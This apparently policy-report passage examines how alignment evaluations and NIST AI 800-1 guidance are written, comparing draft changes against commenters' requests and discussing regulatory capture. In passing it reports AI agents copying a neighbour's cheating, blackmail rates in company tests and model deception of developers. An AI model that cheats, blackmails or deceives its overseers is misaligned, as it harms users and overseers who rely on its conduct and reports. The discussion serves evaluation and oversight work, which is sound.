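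In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The experiments are good evidence that exposure causes cheating, because Vaid varied what agents saw and, in some experiments, changed only the label. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time could correctly report a cheating rate of 2 per cent and still badly mislead a company that planned to use hundreds of agents together.

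The EU Code's list of propensities includes colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them, but not copying a teammate's bad habits. The chairs said their list was incomplete, so a signatory can't use the omission as an excuse. They also require tests to match how companies will use a model, which should lead developers of models for large teams of agents to test them in teams.

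### The danger of fixing a test too early

Governments might not close these gaps by choosing a good alignment test and requiring or recommending it. An experiment at Anthropic suggests why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits.

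Other kinds of training carried over better. When the researchers taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. So an improved test score can reflect a real change in behaviour or merely practice with similar cases, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

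This is one company's result on its own older models, and it may not apply to every alignment test. But if a government guide named one test, every developer would have a reason to train its models to do well on it. This could happen without any intent to game the test, because a training team that sees a bad score will naturally collect examples of the problem and train the model to avoid them. The civil rights groups gave NIST a related warning that evaluation frameworks often become targets for developers.

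Keeping the questions secret would help, but perhaps not enough. Gray Swan does this, and NIST uses hidden data in a voluntary testing programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the programme starts with only a few datasets and tasks. Secrecy prevents a developer from training on the exact test, but in Anthropic's experiment, training on similar cases was enough to improve the score. A guide that described the kind of situation in the test would let developers write similar cases without seeing the questions.

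A fixed test can also become too easy. The chairs of the EU Code recommended that the Commission review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling at the rate METR found, it will grow more than tenfold in those two years. A test built around one-hour tasks would still be official when agents could complete tasks longer than ten hours, which give them many more chances to cut corners.

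Leaving everything open also has drawbacks. Anthropic's 84 per cent for blackmail and OpenAI's 2 per cent for signs of deception measure such different things that nobody can use them to compare the two companies. Developers can also choose the tests their models do well on.

A guide could specify a procedure instead of a particular test. It could ask the developer to run a common test, then have an outside evaluator build a second one from situations that the training team hasn't seen. The developer would publish both results. If a model cheated in 1 per cent of the familiar cases and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, a hospital considering it would know to plan for the higher rate.

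## Does it matter that interested parties write the references?

An author's interests matter most where a document settles a question of judgement that readers can't easily check, and alignment evaluation involves many such questions. If a company writes a test of whether a model can do arithmetic, anyone can rerun it and catch a mistake, but if it writes advice on how independent testers should be, a self-serving sentence can look sensible.

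It is harder to tell how often companies take advantage of this. NIST AI 800-1 is a useful case because outsiders can compare its two drafts with the requests people made between them. NIST did not turn down any of the main requests from the AI companies' own group, but the group had asked for little. Several changes that made the draft easier for developers to meet were not in its letter.

### What critics and defenders argue

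Critics say companies write rules they can already meet. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules meant to protect the public towards its own interests. This doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose a developer's own staff attack each model before release and find real flaws. If NIST asks them how to test safeguards, they will sincerely recommend a skilled red team. A rule requiring outside attackers would cost the developer money and perhaps delay a release, so its staff have little reason to propose one. Readers of the finished guidance see good advice and don't notice that it never calls for outside attackers.

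Rules that a large company already follows can also hurt its rivals. A documentation duty that costs $200,000 a year is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but a ten-person start-up may have to give up an engineer to pay for it.

Defenders reply that developers know things other authors don't. In its letter on the first draft of AI 800-1, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) pointed out that a product may automatically add text to a user's prompt to strengthen the model's protections. Someone who tests only the underlying model would then get a misleading picture of the product. Excluding developers wouldn't produce neutral authors, since non-profits have donors and contractors want more contracts.

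Defenders also argue that any one party has limited influence. ISO needs a two-thirds majority to approve a standard, and an agency that asks for comments can ignore them. HackerOne's *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one such case. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws, and it had recommended that NIST include them in a profile on AI and cyber security. NIST's preliminary draft reflected several of the company's other ideas but left out bug bounties, the recommendation closest to its business.

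The defenders' most practical argument is that guidance can't protect anyone if nobody can apply it. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, asked NIST to label practices in AI 800-1 "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. That label would suit the companies asked to follow the practices, but the complaint is reasonable. A developer told to estimate the chance that terrorists will misuse its model, without a method for doing so, may simply guess.

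Whether it matters that interested parties write the references depends largely on whether other participants notice what companies leave out and can get it added. The two drafts of AI 800-1 provide a partial test of this.

### Twenty requests and what NIST did with them

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft in July 2024 and accepted comments until 9 September. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society gave feedback. The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025.

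The table tracks five submissions from the Forum, METR, GovAI, RAND and, jointly, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. To avoid picking convenient examples, it includes every main request in each group's own summary. METR and RAND each summarise their requests in one sentence, so the verdicts on those requests are less precise.

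"In full" means the January draft makes the requested change, and "in part" means it makes some of it. Advice already in the July draft doesn't count. The comparison covers the main text, the general appendices, and the attacker profiles in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

| Who asked | Request | What the January draft does | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Explicitly use "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to existing tools | Applies the guidance to marginal risk | In full |
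| Frontier Model Forum | Explain which outside experts are relevant | Recommends subject experts for chemical and biological risks, but has no general definition | In part |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warn about publishing too much detail on tests | Adds warnings about sensitive information, but not about test questions reaching training data | In part |
| Frontier Model Forum | Distinguish models from the systems built on them | Suggests testing both, but doesn't define the difference | In part |
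| METR | Expand the advice on capability elicitation | Names prompts, supporting software and fine-tuning as methods | In part |
| METR | Expand the advice on robust safeguards | Warns that safeguards are often "brittle", but adds little on making them robust | In part |
| GovAI | Specify which models are covered and when the practices matter most | Lets practices vary with a developer's size and resources, but keeps the definition | In part |
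| GovAI | Include capability thresholds, not only risk thresholds | Matches capabilities to protections, but sets no thresholds | In part |
| GovAI | Recommend safety frameworks as companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit | Recommends an organisational plan, but mentions the Seoul promises only for transparency reports | In part |
| GovAI | Recommend a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use | Doesn't recommend one | No |
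| GovAI | Adapt monitoring after release to AI agents | Doesn't mention agents in its monitoring advice | No |
| RAND | Give more specific advice on bounties | Suggests learning from software companies' bug bounties | In part |
| RAND | Give more specific advice on threat profiles | Lists what a profile should contain and describes types of attacker | In full |
| RAND | Give more specific advice on risk thresholds | Removes the practice of setting them | No |
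| CDT and Data & Society | Cover bias, discrimination and false answers | Still leaves them out | No |
| CDT and Data & Society | Involve social scientists, public health experts and advocacy groups | Adds "diversity of perspectives" as a factor in choosing red teams | In part |
| CDT and Data & Society | Tell companies that build on a model how far its tests and safeguards hold up | Warns them that their changes can affect risk, but doesn't ask developers to explain the limits | In part |
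| CDT and Data & Society | Strengthen red-teaming with experts, training in known attacks and realistic settings | Adds subject expertise and tests of finished products, but no training | In part |
| CDT and Data & Society | Help developers interpret test results | Adds a guide to what different tests can show, and recommends qualitative assessments too | In full |
| CDT and Data & Society | Explain how developers should decide what risk is acceptable, and make them more open about it | Asks them to document how they choose protections, but not how they weigh benefits against risks | In part |

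NIST adopted three requests in full, 13 in part and four not at all. Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, NIST's January draft tells developers to "articulate evidence" that their planned protections are adequate, so a generous reader might say that NIST adopted part of the safety case.

The Forum did best, with no rejections. But if four of the 20 requests had been rejected at random, the Forum would still have had no rejections about 38 per cent of the time. It had also mostly asked NIST to clarify or elaborate, and an agency can grant a request for clarification with one sentence. GovAI wanted new duties, and CDT and Data & Society wanted a wider scope.

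The Forum's one complete success was a small change. The July draft already recommended that developers compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker, and the January draft added the Forum's preferred name for this comparison.

The marginal-risk approach makes sense when a model only repeats what a search engine would find, but it is weaker if the "existing tools" include last year's models. Suppose each of ten successive models helps an attacker 5 per cent more than the one before. The tenth would then help 63 per cent more than the model that preceded the first, although no single release added much.

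GovAI made its requests easier to adopt by suggesting changes to specific passages. Its appendix lists 17 changes, and NIST used none of the new wording in the practices it was written for. NIST did adopt at least one of the ideas, as the January draft tells developers to plan for physical security as well as information security. NIST was right not to copy everything, because one suggested passage describes the most capable models as those trained with "less than" 10^26 operations, when GovAI plainly meant more. Copying that passage would have put the heaviest duties on developers of the smaller models.

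### Changes that made the draft easier to meet

A list of requests doesn't show everything that changed. The Institute also weakened several passages that would have constrained developers.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer | Consider independence as one factor among several |
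| Unacceptable risk | Identify what level of risk is unacceptable | Match expected capabilities to protections |
| Release decisions | Consider modifying, delaying or cancelling a release | Consider modifying or delaying it |
| Safeguards | Establish "reliable evidence" that they work | Establish "evidence" that they work |
| Accountability | Inform independent people who can disclose failings publicly | Inform other organisations "as appropriate" |

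The change to red teams matters most for outside evaluators. A developer that used only its own staff was plainly ignoring the advice as worded in July. The January wording allows it to say it considered independence and decided that expertise mattered more.

The Forum's letter doesn't ask for any of these changes. Some are closer to what non-profits wanted. GovAI argued that risk estimates were too unreliable for thresholds based on them to determine whether a developer releases a model, although it wanted capability thresholds to play a larger part in that decision. CDT and Data & Society worried that readers would take the July draft to forbid releasing a model with risks its developer couldn't reduce, even when the benefits clearly outweighed them. Dropping the word "canceled" fits that complaint better than it fits anything in the Forum's letter. But NIST also weakened the advice on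 independent red teams, which the two organisations had called important.

Some of the changes expanded the guidance. The Institute extended its advice on publishing evaluations to tests carried out after release. It also widened the process for handling complaints, which had covered only employees and contractors, to include the public. It still advised developers to halt work on a model if they couldn't protect it well enough from theft.

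### Why adoption doesn't prove influence

Several groups often ask for the same thing. GovAI and CDT both discussed models whose weights anyone can download, and Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, asked for more guidance on open-source AI. NIST then adapted the draft to such models. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI, has since written that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomes changes in line with the group's earlier feedback, although the group campaigned for stricter rules on AI. Both groups can be right that the text matches what they asked for, even if neither caused the changes.

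NIST may also have had its own reasons. A presidential national security memorandum, issued in October 2024 after the comment period closed, told the Institute to write guidance on testing and managing AI risks, and the January draft cites it. The new detail on biological attackers may therefore come more from the memorandum than from RAND. Officials also had four months to think, and may have expected the administration that took office days after the draft to prefer lighter guidance.

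Even a close match in wording can mislead. SIIA wanted some practices labeled "aspirational". The July draft had used that word for its objectives, but in January the Institute replaced it with "target". It also added a footnote acknowledging that the state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully, which was much of SIIA's point. Someone who searched only for "aspirational" would miss the footnote and conclude that NIST had moved firmly against the trade group.

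A letter also shows only what a group was willing to write down. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the Institute before the comment period ended, so their staff could presumably make suggestions in conversation. A group may ask only for what it expects to get, which makes it look more influential than it is.

Conflicting requests are more informative. RAND wanted more specific advice on risk thresholds, GovAI wanted less reliance on them, and NIST removed them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted NIST to reorganise the objectives around a model's life cycle. NIST kept its seven objectives and added a diagram linking them to the life cycle, which looks like a compromise.

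A stronger test would start before the new draft comes out. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in responses to NIST on AI agent security, including limited permissions and monitoring that lets someone undo an agent's actions. Researchers could record now who asked for what, then compare that record with NIST's eventual guidance. If the guidance included a request that only one company had made, in that company's own words, that would be much better evidence of influence than anything in the AI 800-1 comparison.

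### Research on influence

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, applies a larger version of this test to more than 30 binding US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. The paper suggests that the quantity and quality of business comments may be part of the reason. The pattern could differ for voluntary guidance, because companies can ignore it and so have less reason to fight it.

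The closest research on AI relies on interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts which outcomes would amount to capture in the United States and how companies try to bring them about. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider, thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research.

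These numbers count how often the seventeen experts raised a concern, not how often companies succeed. A group that small can identify ways influence might work but can't measure it. The experts' most common answer also shows a limit of comparing drafts, because commenters usually respond to an agenda that officials have already set.

AI 800-1 is a good example. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, accepted the draft's focus on misuse but noted the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. The January draft still excludes accidental harms, and it no longer lists aiding "deception and obfuscation" among the examples of misuse in its introduction. None of the 20 main requests in the table was for tests of whether a model deceives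 its developers.

President Biden's executive order asked for guidelines on safety, security and trustworthiness, so the Institute could have chosen a wider scope. The comments don't show whether anyone outside government encouraged it to focus on misuse. The Institute may have started with the risks that security officials understood best.

### How far the evidence from medicine carries over

Medicine has much better evidence on what happens when interested parties pay for research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined studies comparing company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. At the first ratio, if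 50 of every 100 other trials favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

The sponsored trials didn't look worse on the usual checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A company can run a careful trial and still favour its product by comparing it with a weak rival or not publishing an unwelcome result. Companies may also sponsor treatments they already have good reason to think will work, so sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference.

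The lesson about choosing the question applies well to AI testing. A developer can follow every rule on sample sizes and repeated trials while testing its model only in situations where the model behaves well. An official who checks the statistics will find nothing wrong. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to choose at least some of the situations.

The figure of 1.27 doesn't apply to AI guidance. Drug trials have outcomes that researchers can compare across many sponsors, whereas a guidance document has no result that is favourable or unfavourable in the same sense. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's system card, which researchers could compare with independent tests of the same model if both used similar tasks and gave the model similar tools. The comparison with medicine is weak for a company paper that only supplies a definition.

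### Which remedies would help?

Publishing affiliations and minutes would help outsiders see who proposed a rule. This takes little effort, since committees already know who attends. Some people might speak less frankly if their employers could read every remark, but minutes that record proposals and reasons without quoting individuals would mostly avoid this. After its inquiry into JTC 21, the European Ombudsman also encouraged more transparency.

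The equivalent here would be a list of commenters' requests with NIST's answer to each. If 70 commenters made five requests each and an official spent ten minutes on each answer, the list would take about 58 hours, which is little for a document that officials spent months revising. The list would have shown why NIST weakened the advice on independent red teams, which comparing drafts cannot explain.

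Requiring consultants to name their clients, as the IEEE already does, would deal with hidden interests. Some consultants have confidentiality agreements and would have to leave or renegotiate them, and a standards body would find it hard to catch someone who lied. The rule would still be worthwhile because it would give honest consultants a clear duty and make concealment riskier for the rest.

Paid places for civil society would bring in people who can't afford to attend. If a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, five would cost €500,000, which is affordable for the EU but a lot for a small standards body. Whoever pays also has to choose the experts, and could choose agreeable ones.

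The AI 800-1 comparison suggests that a place in the process isn't enough to shape the guidance. GovAI, CDT and Data & Society all belonged to NIST's consortium and wrote detailed comments, yet NIST adopted only one of their 11 main requests in full. Money would help more if it paid experts to draft text before a company's version becomes the starting point.

Peer review would address weak evidence. A statistician would probably have asked the Network why it recommended tuning on 70–80 per cent of the test questions. Reviewing every citation would be wasteful, but the Network could start with the nine works it sends evaluators to for practical detail. Two reviewers spending two days on each work would need 36 working days between them. They could check whether a method works, but they couldn't decide how much cheating a hospital should accept. In such a small field, they might well also be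 the authors' colleagues.

Experts at the University of Birmingham have proposed a larger change, which is for the European Commission to write common specifications while the standards bodies write their standards. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Under the AI Act, following them gives companies the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. The Act treats them as a fallback, for example when standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights. Writing them in parallel would let elected governments and their officials make more of the value judgements. It would also give the standards bodies a reason to hurry and a text to compare with their own.

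The drawback is that two groups would do similar work, and companies might have to follow two texts that disagree. The Commission would also need more technical staff or contractors. For a specification on testing whether models deceive people, it would probably turn to the few organisations that already design such tests. It would therefore have to publish who wrote each draft and who else had paid them, or companies and campaigners would soon ask it the questions they now ask CEN and CENELEC.
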